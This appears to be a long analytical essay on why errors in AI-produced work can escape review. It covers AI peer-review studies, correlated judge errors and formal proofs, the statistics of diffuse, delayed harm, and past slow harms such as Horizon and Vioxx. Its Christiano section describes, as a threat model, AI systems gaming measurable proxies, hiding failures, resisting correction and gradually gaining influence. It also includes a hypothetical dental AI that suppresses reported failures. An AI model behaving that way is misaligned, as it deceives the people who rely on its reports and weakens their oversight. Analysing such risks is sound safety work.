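In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and to two commercial reviewing tools. His first set of errors was too easy for the models, so he made subtler ones, often by deleting a sentence. The best system, a version of GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so the improvement came from using different systems.

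The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. Litvak removed the details of one paper's preregistration (a public record of the research plan, made before the study) and a statement that the researchers had reported every measure and exclusion. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published the one that worked. Omissions are hard to spot because every remaining sentence may be true, and the reviewer has to think of what should be there. Litvak believes a careful reviewer would have asked about the missing details, but he didn't test any people.

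If the eleven systems in his results had missed errors independently, the chance of even one error getting past all of them would have been less than 2%. Seven errors did, so some must be hard for all of these systems.

Nguyen and colleagues got a similar result by combining six models, which together caught 83.3% of the planted errors. Their best system was better at catching flaws in experiments (85.2%) than small changes to formulas (47.3%). They checked 40 of the planted errors by hand and found that two weren't errors and five were debatable, so some of those the system missed may not have been real errors. The best systems in both studies caught a much larger share than the medical reviewers described earlier, who found about a third, though the papers and errors were different.

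Neither study measured how often the systems object to sound work. GPT-5.5 caught 71 errors in Litvak's ten papers but made 512 comments in total. Nobody has checked whether the other comments identify real faults in the original papers or are false alarms. Together, the eleven systems made 3,641 comments, or about 364 per paper before removing duplicates, and someone would have to sort through them to find the 93 errors they caught. When Nguyen and colleagues opened OpenAIReview to the public, users liked 407 comments and disliked 283. An AI judge attributed 38.5% of the dislikes to false alarms, but users voted on only 2.5% of all comments.

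Lee and colleagues' study has the advantage that the students had made the errors themselves. The AI reviewers reported serious problems that about five student reviewers and the course instructor had not raised. Some were bugs in code that ran normally but calculated the wrong thing, such as an epidemic model that counted recoveries where it should have counted new infections. An ordinary AI model found these bugs, which are the kind of silent error that the argument is about.

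The same AI reviewers all missed 271 issues that people had raised. More than half concerned what a statistical result meant or whether the argument held together. For example, people recognised when the data could not determine a parameter, while the AI reviewers treated this as a failed search for the best value. Each AI reviewer could make at most 15 points, which may explain some of the misses. Still, the pattern is consistent with AI review working better on crisp tasks than on fuzzy ones.

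### Checking a paper against its records

AI reviewers do much better when they can see how the work was done. DiscoveryAgent, a research system from Stanford University and other institutions, saves each query, result and version of its code, and an "audit agent" can search these records to answer a scientist's questions. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, altered a paper based on the system's work so that it misreported some of the results, then gave eight people an hour to find the errors. Four had the paper and the code, and the other four also had the records and an audit agent.

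The people with the audit agent found 14 planted errors in total, an average of 3.5 each, while those without it found one, an average of 0.25. The difference is large enough to be encouraging even with so few people, but the study can't show how much of it came from the AI system and how much from the records. The group with the audit agent also submitted 19 findings that matched no planted error, which may or may not have been real faults.

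In a separate test without people, Queen and colleagues altered 25 of 50 claims and asked an AI auditor to find them. On a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards finding the false claims and penalises false alarms, the auditor scored 0.965 with the records and 0.268 with only the report. As in Luo and colleagues' study, the reviewer did much better with more evidence.

In both tests, the planted errors were contradictions between the report and the records. If an AI system makes a bad choice and reports it faithfully, there is no contradiction to find. Audits can sometimes catch these errors too. An audit after one of the team's own projects found that DiscoveryAgent had treated genes as related because their names began with the same letters. Any biologist, once told, could see this was wrong. A bad choice that looked sensible to both the auditor and the biologist would probably have survived.

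### Nine judges, two votes

Adding more reviewers can make up for the unreliability of one if they make their mistakes independently. If nine such judges are each right 70% of the time, a majority of them will be right about 90% of the time. Kohli (2026) measured how far real models fall short of this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. He gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence in each pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. He counted an answer as correct if it matched the most common choice among 100 people.

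The models tended to be wrong about the same pairs. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.391, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that they always coincide. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Here *n* is the number of judges and *r* is their average correlation. For Kohli's panel, the formula gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding judges with the same average correlation could not raise the result above 1 / *r*, or about 2.6.

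All nine models agreed on 319 pairs, and they were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%. Some answers counted as wrong may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the answer key is only a majority opinion. But Kohli got almost the same result (1.99 effective judges) on a test with definite answers. He also estimated that ten people judging the sentences would be equivalent to four to six independent judges, so people also share errors, but less than these models do.

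*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models, which had to pick the better of two AI responses. *SynthAVE* (2026) applied it to labels on products sold online.

| Panel | Judges | Average correlation | Effective judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven developers | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
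| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, six leading models and five small ones | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| *SynthAVE*, various models and prompts | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The panel of three leading models is the most worrying, because people would most want these models as reviewers. They were right about 92% of the time, but they shared more of their errors than the weaker models did. Suppose that two such judges are each wrong in 80 of 1,000 cases. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 6 cases. With a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong in about 48, so the second judge is right in only about 32 of the 80 cases that the first gets wrong.

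Using a second judge from a different company may not help much. In Hossain and colleagues' main test, leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as three Google models did. *SynthAVE* found a larger benefit, with a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Its panel also did better than any single judge, but in Kohli's tests the best single judge roughly matched or beat the panel on every task.

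A second model can help catch errors. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had one model answer exam questions and measured how improbable a second model rated each answer. Given one wrong answer and one right answer, this measure picked out the wrong one 73% of the time on average, compared with 59% for the first model's own uncertainty and 50% for guessing. The second model didn't have to be larger or more accurate. However, all the models in the study were small, and Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that stronger models may have fewer differences for this method to use.

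These results differ from Litvak's, where adding systems raised the number of errors caught from 71 to 93, because Kohli counted votes while Litvak pooled objections. If one reviewer out of nine notices a fault, it is outvoted eight to one, but pooling passes its objection on to a person. Pooling makes much better use of a few independent reviewers if the person can tell which objections are right, as is usually possible with a bug in a program. On a fuzzy task that is hard to supervise, the person has no reliable way to decide between one model that objects and eight that approve.

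Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find out which errors the judges on a panel share. This is good advice wherever experts can supply the correct answers. But there are no trusted examples for work that no expert can assess, so nobody can measure how reliable the judges' agreement is.

### What a proof assistant checks

Formal proof avoids many of these problems because it does not rely on anyone judging whether an argument is convincing. It doesn't matter how many bad proofs a model tried first, or whether any person could have thought of the one that worked. The most prominent proof assistant in this year's AI mathematics is Lean, in which users write both the statement and its proof as code.

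Formal checking of AI proofs had its first major public test on 8 September, when OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal AI system had solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the question is whether a smooth flow can break down, with some quantity becoming infinite. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, about ten thousand agents worked on the proof for 88 hours, and translating it into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

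People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it does. The Navier–Stokes problem has several versions, and OpenAI's proof is about a fluid pushed by an outside force. Most people who talk about the problem mean the version without a force, so they could easily conclude too much from a correct proof.

The written proof may also differ from the one that Lean checked. On 6 October, a team led by the Cambridge mathematician Anders Hansen showed that this had happened with OpenAI's proof, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The mismatch therefore probably doesn't invalidate the result, but Lean's check of the code doesn't verify the paper. Outside experts took four weeks to point out the mismatch, even though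 the result was one of the most closely watched of the year.

Few results will get that much attention. In September, OpenAI said that the same model had resolved more than 100 further open problems, according to Gusev and Bernal Neira. Hindustan Times describes a flood of papers from AI companies that people can barely follow. Mathematicians have to read the argument for a result unless it comes with a Lean proof. In that case they can check only the statement, which is far less work.

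Later results have been even harder for people to understand. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. OpenAI had asked five outside physicists to assess it, and on 10 November they said they were satisfied. They had checked that the roughly one million lines of Lean code addressed the right problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes them as saying they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not published.

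On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had produced with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checking programs the next day and that every step passed. Alpöge admits that he doesn't fully understand the parts that Claude worked out.

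Understanding AI concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all of those programs had unnoticed bugs. That is fair for the proof's steps, but the programs can't confirm that the statement being proved is the Riemann hypothesis. In late November, nobody outside Alpöge's team had reported checking this, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. The same was true of a second Navier–Stokes proof, by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, which covers the version without an outside force. That proof also depends on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released.

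These gaps are probably temporary. To check the statement, a mathematician needs to read only the statement, the definitions it uses and any extra assumptions, and can ignore the millions of lines that prove it. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told The New York Times that he was 98 or 99% certain that the Riemann proof was correct.

### Work that has no formal statement

Programmers can also use formal proof, because a program is precise enough for them to prove that it meets a specification. But specifications are easy to get wrong. Suppose a programmer asks for a proof that a sorting program always returns its list in order. A program that throws the list away and returns an empty one satisfies this, because an empty list is in order. She also has to specify that the output contains the same items as the input. This requirement is well known for sorting, but when a program decides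 which patients a hospital should see first, people may disagree about what the specification should be, or fail to think of something important.

In many kinds of work, the doubtful part is a claim about the world. A proof can show that a program calculated a drug's side effects correctly from the readings it kept, but not that the readings it dropped were false. Most judgement calls in research are like this, including those about whether an AI system is safe.

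The first step of the argument therefore applies to less work than it would if people were the only reviewers. Mathematics with a short, clear statement is mostly safe from uncheckable errors, and AI reviewers can already find many bugs, contradictions and flawed experiments, especially when they have the full records. They are worse at noticing omissions and judging what results mean. An assumption that all the leading models share is even harder to catch, because using more of those models as reviewers would only produce more approvals.

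## Why the damage would be diffuse, delayed and hard to attribute

When every reviewer misses a flaw in a piece of work, people can still learn about it from the damage it does. The third step of the argument is that people would often learn little from the damage AI errors do, because it would be spread thinly across many people, arrive late and be hard to trace to its cause.

Harm can be diffuse, delayed or hard to attribute without being the other two. A phone company that overcharges every customer by two cents does diffuse harm, but it is immediate and anyone with a bill can trace it. A dam with a badly designed foundation may stand for 20 years before it floods a town. That harm is delayed, but it happens in one place, and engineers can usually work out why. When an airliner disappears over an ocean, many people die at once, but investigators may never learn the cause.

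The damage in this invented case is diffuse, delayed and hard to attribute. Suppose dentists use an AI system that recommends how to prepare a tooth and what to fill it with. Without the system, 2.0% of fillings fail within five years, but a subtle error in its advice raises the rate to 2.1%. Dentists follow the advice for a million fillings a month, or 10 million in ten months.

### 10,000 extra failures

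At the new rate, 210,000 of those 10 million fillings will fail, up from 200,000 at the old rate, so 10,000 people will need another filling because of the advice. If a replacement costs $200, the total cost is $2 million, or 20 cents for each filling that followed the advice.

If a dentist does 1,000 fillings, on average about 20 would fail without the advice and 21 with it. Chance alone often moves that number by four or five in either direction, so she could not notice the difference.

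Researchers could compare a group of fillings that followed the advice with a group that didn't. A standard formula gives the number they would need in each group:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates, 0.020 and 0.021. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the advice had no effect, the study would wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so if the rise is real, the study has an 80% chance of detecting it. The formula gives about 315,000 fillings in each group, and our dentist would need 315 years to collect one group.

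The number is so large because the formula divides by the square of a very small difference. If the advice had doubled the failure rate to 4%, about 1,140 fillings in each group would be enough. If it had raised the rate half as much as it did, to 2.05%, researchers would need about 1.25 million in each.

Diffuse harm can still be detected, but someone has to pool the records, because individual dentists and patients can't see it. Dentists have followed the advice 10 million times, so anyone with all the records and a fair comparison group would have far more cases than the formula requires.

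Diffuse harm can also be serious. The calculation would be exactly the same if each failure were a death.

### 30,000 flawed fillings still in use

A bad filling causes no trouble until it fails. Until then it is a latent error, and if such errors enter use at a steady rate, their number settles at:

latent errors in use = errors introduced per month × average months until discovery

This is Little's law, which also gives the number of customers in a shop from how many arrive each hour and how long they stay. In the dental case, the advice adds 1,000 bad fillings a month. If they fail evenly over the five years, the average one lasts 30 months, and the number in use settles at 30,000.

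It takes five years to reach that level, and the early figures are reassuring because only about 830 of the 10,000 extra failures happen in the first ten months.

"Discovery" here means only that a bad filling has failed and a dentist has replaced it. Dentists could replace 1,000 of these fillings every month without anyone suspecting the advice. If someone found and corrected the error after five years, it would cause no more bad fillings, but 30,000 would remain among the 60 million that dentists had placed on the system's advice. Recalling every patient to find the bad fillings would probably cost more than waiting for them to fail.

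The formula also shows that a better model could leave as many latent errors as a worse one. If the better model makes half as many errors, but they take twice as long to surface, the number of latent errors doesn't change. This could easily happen if training removes the obvious errors first.

Rapid growth makes the delay more misleading. Suppose use of the advice doubles every year. Most of today's failures then come from older fillings, placed when far fewer dentists used the system. The extra failures that appear this month would be only about 28% of the number that this month's fillings will eventually produce. An analyst can avoid this underestimate by tracking all the fillings from a given month, but this takes five years.

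Many errors surface much sooner than this. The argument about delay applies only to work whose results take months or years to appear.

### A one-in-21 chance

Suppose a patient's filling fails, and she wants to know whether the AI system's advice was to blame. Epidemiologists, who study disease in populations, start from the relative risk (*RR*), which is the failure rate with the advice divided by the rate without it. Here it is 2.1 / 2.0, or 1.05. The usual estimate of the chance that the advice caused her failure is:

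probability of causation = (*RR* − 1) / *RR*

This comes to 0.05 / 1.05, or about 5%. Of the 210,000 failures, 10,000 would not have happened without the advice, so the chance that the advice caused any given failure is 1 in 21.

In a civil court, a claimant normally has to show a probability above 50% that the defendant caused the harm. By the formula, this requires a relative risk above 2. *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*, a post on a lawyer's blog, quotes two American rulings from 1982 that use this threshold. In both cases, Cook and Padgett, people had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after a swine flu vaccination.

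Under this test, all 210,000 patients would lose their cases, including the 10,000 whom the advice had harmed. If the advice had instead raised the failure rate to 4.2%, the probability would be about 52%. Every patient could then win, although nearly half of them would have lost the filling anyway.

Better research would not help an individual patient much. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), written for judges, explains that epidemiology concentrates on general causation, or whether something can cause a disease, using evidence about groups. A large enough study could prove that the advice makes fillings fail without identifying any filling that failed because of it. That might be enough for a regulator, who could order the developer to correct the advice without naming any victims. The low probability is therefore a bigger obstacle to lawsuits than to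 regulation.

A regulator would still have to believe that the 5% rise was real. *Small Relative Risks and Causation (General & Specific)*, another post on the same blog, notes that small relative risks raise concerns about bias and confounding, which is when some other difference between the groups produces the result. Smoking raises the risk of lung cancer more than tenfold, and it is hard to think of another difference between smokers and non-smokers that could account for that. But a 5% rise in failed fillings might only mean that the dentists who bought the AI system have patients who eat slightly more sugar. Confounding could just as easily hide a real rise of this size.

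### Why 5% may be too low

A well-known flaw of the formula is that it counts only the extra failures, when the advice may have caused others. Greenland (1999), in *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*, says that presenting the result as the probability of causation without qualification is one of the most common errors expert witnesses make.

For example, the advice might make a filling fail in its second year instead of its fourth. The patient loses two years of use, but the number of failures within five years doesn't change. Lawyers disagree about how much this matters. Tortini's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) objects to a legal reference work that treats such cases as a reason to distrust the formula, because epidemiologists can calculate the relative risk separately for different periods after exposure. In the dental case,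 a separate count for the second year would show more failures. But researchers would need a reliable date for each failure, and they would have fewer cases to compare in each year.

The advice could also help some patients and harm others. Suppose it saves 40,000 fillings that would have failed and ruins 50,000 that would have lasted. The total number of failures still rises by only 10,000, from 200,000 to 210,000, but the advice has caused 50,000 of the 210,000, or about 24%. The 5% is therefore safer to treat as a minimum, provided the comparison was fair. Even 24% is less than half of what a court would require.

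### Records, shared blame and comparison groups

In the example so far, researchers know which fillings followed the advice. In practice, a dentist's notes may not mention the advice, just as a scientific paper may not mention that an AI system did the analysis. Suppose that the two groups are the same size, but the records put 20% of each group's fillings in the wrong group. The measured failure rates would be 2.08% and 2.02%, so the difference would shrink from 0.1 to 0.06 percentage points. To detect it, researchers would need about 875,000 fillings in each group instead of 315,000.

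One of the more practical remedies is for AI systems to keep better records. A dentist may not remember why she chose a material three years ago, but the software can save its recommendation and the information behind it. Auditors of AI-written research did much better when they had logs, as earlier sections described. The dental software's logs would help researchers sort the fillings into the right groups, though they wouldn't show which failures the advice had caused.

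Blame is harder to assign when several causes combine. A filling might fail because the system recommended a thin layer, the dentist didn't dry the tooth properly and the patient grinds her teeth at night. If any one of these had been absent, the filling would have lasted. A page from PBS, the American public broadcaster, illustrates this with an example from the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman, in which a disease has three combinations of causes that account for 50%, 30% and 20% of cases. One cause is part of all three combinations and another is part of the first two, so the first is responsible for 100% of cases and the second for 80%.

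These shares add up to more than 100% because a case can have several causes, and removing any one of them would prevent it. The developer could therefore stop many failures by correcting the advice, even if dentists remained careless. But the developer, the dentist and the maker of the filling can also each truthfully say that the failure wouldn't have happened without someone else's mistake.

The comparison group could also disappear. If every dentist follows the same advice, every practice will have a failure rate of 2.1%, and none will look unusual. Researchers could compare this rate with the one from before the system existed, but materials, diets and patients' ages will have changed too, and any of these could easily move the rate by a tenth of a percentage point. The error would be much easier to find if some dentists kept working without the system, or if the developer introduced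 it in a few randomly chosen regions first.

### Christiano's broader version

In the dental case, people can at least count the failures. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a broader problem, in which the measurements themselves become misleading. Part I begins by contrasting goals that are easy to measure with goals that aren't. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and see which ones work. But no quick test shows whether they have helped Bob decide if Alice would create the kind of society he wants. Christiano draws the same contrast between reducing reported crime and preventing crime, and between increasing wealth on paper and gaining real control over resources.

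People already find it easier to pursue goals they can measure than goals they can't. Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap, because it can search a huge number of strategies for ones that raise a score. Companies, police forces and legislatures would use such systems to pursue measurable substitutes for what they want. For a while, people would notice when a substitute went wrong and choose a better one. As the systems became more complicated, people would no longer be able to work this out themselves, and would hand the job to other AI systems that they had also selected by measurable results. A police force that began by trying to reduce complaints might end up suppressing them and hiding its own failures.

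Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when most people agree that things have gone wrong. People would get richer for a while, and well-informed observers would disagree about whether life was getting better. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

Suppose the developer in the dental case trains the system to reduce the number of failures that patients report. The system could do this by recommending better fillings, or by suggesting that dentists tell patients some pain is normal. If it did the latter, the reported rate might fall to 1.9% while the true rate rose to 2.1%. All the formulas above would then give the wrong answer, however many records researchers collected.

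### An economist's objection

The economist Robin Hanson criticised the essay in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He treats the scenario as a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose knowledge and actions it can't fully observe. Agents can exploit this to keep some of the value for themselves. Hanson finds it plausible that such losses grow roughly in line with the value of the work. If AI systems do twice as much for people, people may lose twice as much to them but still gain overall.

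Hanson argues that Christiano is right only if the losses grow so much faster than the benefits that people end up far worse off. He knows of nothing in the large academic literature on the subject that supports this. Economists' models usually assume perfectly rational agents, which are in a sense infinitely clever, yet the losses in these models tend to be modest. He gives the example of a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs advisers, and says it is far from obvious that the child would do worse with cleverer ones.

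This is a serious objection to the more extreme versions of the scenario, and other scholars also think the theory applies to AI. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) uses it together with the law of agency to analyse systems that carry out complex tasks with limited supervision. But the models usually assume that the principal knows what the agent can do and that courts will enforce the contract, and very few of them have a principal who is less capable than the agent. Hanson replies to such complaints that people can criticise any theory for its assumptions, and that those who think AI is a special case have to show why.

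Hanson also lists conditions that make agents harder to manage, including hidden actions and noisy information about outcomes, and the dental case has both. His objection therefore does little to show that people would notice this kind of harm, though it gives some reason to expect the benefits of AI advice to outweigh it.

Christiano's scenario also doesn't need an extraordinary loss on each task. He worries that AI systems would gradually gain influence, so that people could become richer while having less and less say over the future. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he said that once people had delegated work to the equivalent of 100 billion employees, they would no longer have other options, and the system as a whole would be powerful enough to stop them from reversing the change.

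People usually notice when a measurable goal produces a silly result. In the early 1950s, the mathematician George Dantzig tried to plan his own diet with an optimisation method he had invented a few years earlier. The first solution included 500 gallons of vinegar, so he changed the problem. Even a simple check would catch an error like that, but it wouldn't catch a diet with 5% too much salt, which is closer to the error in the dental case.

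Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, suggests five reasons why people who noticed the problem might still fail to correct it. Anyone who gives up the AI systems may lose out to competitors, and powerful people who benefit from the systems may lobby against reform. It may be unclear whether the systems do more harm than good. Society may come to depend on them, and the systems may resist being changed. All but the third of these reasons could apply even if everyone agreed about the cause of the harm.

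In a comment on Clarke's post, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah says he considers dependence and resistance the most important of the five. He also points out that AI systems are easier to inspect than people, so an institution that replaced its staff with them one at a time might not become harder to understand. Clarke largely accepts this but thinks competition could push institutions towards less interpretable designs.

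Christiano's account and most of the replies to it are scenarios rather than forecasts based on data. His account makes a coherent case that very large-scale harm could lack a clear starting point. The dental case needs much weaker assumptions, because it requires only one mistaken recommendation and a common kind of failure.

### When one flaw fails everywhere at once

Copied errors can also cause sudden disasters. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The harm was widespread, but immediate, obvious and easy to trace.

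Suppose an AI system writes the software for 10 million payment terminals. If a bug gives each terminal an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of breaking down during the year, about 10,000 will break down at different times and places, and shopkeepers will replace them. If the bug instead has a 1-in-1,000 chance of stopping every terminal at once on a particular date, the average number of breakdowns is still 10,000, but most likely there will be none. If the bug does take effect, 10 million shops will be unable to take card payments on the same morning.

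The normal failure rate matters as much as the trigger. If the dental advice instead caused a jaw disease that normally affects one patient in a million, and harmed one patient in 1,000, the number of cases among 10 million patients would rise from 10 to about 10,010. The advice would harm as many people as before, but the relative risk would be 1,001 and the probability of causation 99.9%. Dentists who had never seen the disease would start to see it every year. For the same reason, a drug that causes a rare and distinctive injury is easier to identify than one that slightly increases heart attacks.

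Some failures are easy to notice because they are large. If a bridge collapses, everyone nearby knows when it happened, and investigators can examine the wreckage and the design. They may find that the same AI system made the same mistake in 200 other bridges, which engineers can then inspect before any more collapse. One visible failure can therefore expose many hidden errors, though probably only if the bridges' owners kept the design records.

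| | Slow damage is more likely when | A sudden event is more likely when |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | each failure depends on local conditions | a date, an update or a shock affects every copy |
| Normal rate | failures of the same kind are common | failures of the same kind are very rare |
| Size of each failure | one person loses a little | one failure can injure many people |
| Timing | failures are spread over years | failures follow quickly or arrive together |
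| Safety margins | other safeguards absorb most of the damage | nothing stops one failure from causing others |

The same errors can move from the left column to the right. Christiano describes something like this in Part II of *What failure looks like*, where a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack causes a few automated systems to fail. Their failures make conditions even less familiar for the other systems, which start to fail as well. Most of Part II is about AI systems that deliberately seek influence, but unintentional errors could also cause such a chain reaction.

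Delay would make such an event worse. If 1,000 flawed designs enter use every month and nothing tests them for 30 months, 30,000 will be in use when the shock arrives. Before the shock, the errors might be no easier to notice than slow damage, but afterwards people would have a date, a list of victims and a good reason to look for the cause.

The third step of the argument is therefore strongest for advice and analysis that make a common kind of failure slightly more frequent, as in medicine, lending or education. It is much weaker for software that runs in identical copies and for structures whose collapse anyone can see.

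## Four slow harms from the past and how they were found

The last step of the argument is that governments get no event to respond to. Slow, hidden harm is much older than AI, so there is a record of what governments have done about it. In four well-documented cases, people relied for years on accounting software, a painkiller, an economics paper and a petrol additive before most of them learned that something was wrong. Governments eventually acted in three of the four cases, though in one of those three they took about half a century.

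### The Post Office's accounting software

In 1999, the UK Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu. Independent postmasters run nearly all of the Post Office's branches, and their contracts made them responsible for any shortfall in the accounts. Bugs in Horizon sometimes made it look as though money was missing. Thousands of postmasters had to repay losses that had never happened, and the Post Office prosecuted many for theft or false accounting. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) estimates that courts convicted about 1,000 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures. Thirteen families say that a relative took their own life because of a false shortfall.

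Before the launch, a few Fujitsu employees discovered that Horizon could produce false losses, and postmasters began complaining almost as soon as they had it. But a postmaster who blamed the software had little chance of proving it. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Summary of the Horizon Issues Judgment*, she could see transaction logs for only the previous 42 days (later 60), and she had no way to record in Horizon that she disputed a figure. A printout of one busy day's transactions would have been as long as a courtroom. Fujitsu held the record of which buttons someone had pressed, and only the Post Office could request it.

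Each case also looked like an ordinary theft. A thousand convictions over about 14 years is roughly 70 a year, in a network of more than 11,000 branches. A judge who saw one case had no particular reason to suspect a pattern. The Post Office had the records to look for a pattern, but it insisted that Horizon's data was reliable.

The victims exposed the problem through years of campaigning and a lawsuit. Postmasters formed a campaign group in 2009, and accountants hired by the Post Office reported faults in Horizon in 2013 (Evennett, 2024, *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Bill*). The Post Office closed its mediation scheme in 2015, and 555 claimants, most of them postmasters, took the Post Office to court.

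The best evidence at the trial was a set of logs in which Fujitsu's engineers had recorded faults as they dealt with them. In one from February 2006, a Fujitsu employee wrote that a problem had "been around for years". The Post Office first denied that some of these logs existed, then said they were irrelevant, and then said they belonged to Fujitsu. It handed over 218,000 error records two weeks before the experts' documents were due. The High Court judge in *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019) ruled that the version of Horizon in use until 2010 was "not remotely robust", and called the engineers' records "a very good means of getting at the truth".

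The judgment alone did not bring a quick remedy. The claimants had just settled for £42.5 million plus costs, but £31 million of that went to the company that financed their case, leaving about £21,000 each. The government set up an inquiry in 2020, and the Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021. By February 2024, courts had overturned only 103 of an estimated 983 convictions.

By then, far more people knew the story. On 1 January 2024, the television channel ITV began showing *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, a four-part drama about the campaign. It had 9.2 million viewers by 9 January, according to The Independent (2024). Euronews (2024) reports that more than a million people signed a petition for the Post Office's former chief executive to lose an honour. On 10 January, the prime minister promised a law to clear the victims.

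The UK Parliament's *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024* took effect on 24 May 2024 and immediately quashed every conviction it covered. Officials later identified 611 people who had at least one conviction quashed, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Victims* (2026). The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* reports that the government had paid about £1.73 billion to more than 14,000 claimants by the end of September 2026.

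The drama probably sped up a slow response that had already begun. The inquiry and the compensation schemes existed before it aired, and on 19 December the responsible minister had told Parliament that he was taking legal advice on what more he could do about the convictions. But the main facts had been public for four years, and nothing important about them changed in the first ten days of January. Richard Moorhead, a member of the board that advises the government on compensation, described a "tidal wave of public and political response" in Exeter Law School's *Professor Richard Moorhead reflects on the impact of Mr Bates* (2024).

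### Vioxx

Vioxx was a painkiller that the American company Merck began selling in 1999, mainly for arthritis. Merck promoted it as easier on the stomach than older drugs, but it raised the risk of a heart attack. Many older people with arthritis have heart attacks anyway, so, as with the dental fillings, doctors couldn't tell which heart attacks the drug had caused.

The first strong warning came in 2000, from a trial of about 8,000 patients. Heart attacks occurred in 0.4% of those who took Vioxx and 0.1% of those who took naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen had protected patients' hearts, which would mean that 0.4% was the normal rate for such patients and Vioxx had not raised the risk. But if the normal rate was 0.1%, Vioxx had quadrupled it. The trial could not settle this because it had no placebo group.

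Researchers at Vanderbilt University made the missing comparison using records from Tennessee's Medicaid programme, the state's health insurance scheme for people on low incomes. Their study covered more than 375,000 people, of whom 202,916 took no drug of this type and 24,132 took Vioxx, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer guide to drug safety. Serious heart disease was more common among people taking high doses, but not among those taking standard doses.

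The answer came from a trial that Merck was running to see whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the colon. It compared a standard dose with a placebo in 2,586 people. Heart attacks, strokes and similar events occurred in 46 people on Vioxx and 26 on the placebo. Those 20 extra cases led Merck to withdraw the drug worldwide in September 2004. The trial was much smaller than the Tennessee study, but it detected a risk at the standard dose that the study had missed. One reason is that the researchers assigned the drug at random, so the two groups were alike in other respects. Another is that many of the patients took it for longer.

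No one knows how many people Vioxx harmed. *Rofecoxib caused excess heart disease* (Mayor, 2005), which uses the drug's chemical name, reports an estimate of 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The estimate comes from a study led by David Graham of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator. He and his colleagues took the increase in risk from Merck's trials and applied it to the number of heart attacks that users would normally have had. They assumed about 8 heart attacks a year per 1,000 people for the low estimate and about 12 for the high one.

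HealthDay's *Study blames Vioxx for up to 140,000 cases of heart disease* (2005) reports that Graham thought up to 40% of the cases might have been fatal, and describes him as a longstanding critic of the drug. His range allows for uncertainty about the normal rate of heart attacks, but not for the possibility that ordinary patients differed from those in the trials, so the true total could be well outside it. The placebo trial's evidence that Vioxx caused harm is much stronger than the evidence for his estimate of how much harm it caused.

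Patients taking Vioxx had heart attacks, strokes and similar events at about 1.92 times the yearly rate of patients taking the placebo. By the formula for the probability of causation, the chance that the drug caused any given case among Vioxx patients was about 48%, just below what a civil court normally requires. Merck nevertheless agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American lawsuits, without admitting fault. A low probability of causation is evidently less of an obstacle when tens of thousands of people make a claim at once and a company faces years of unpredictable jury trials.

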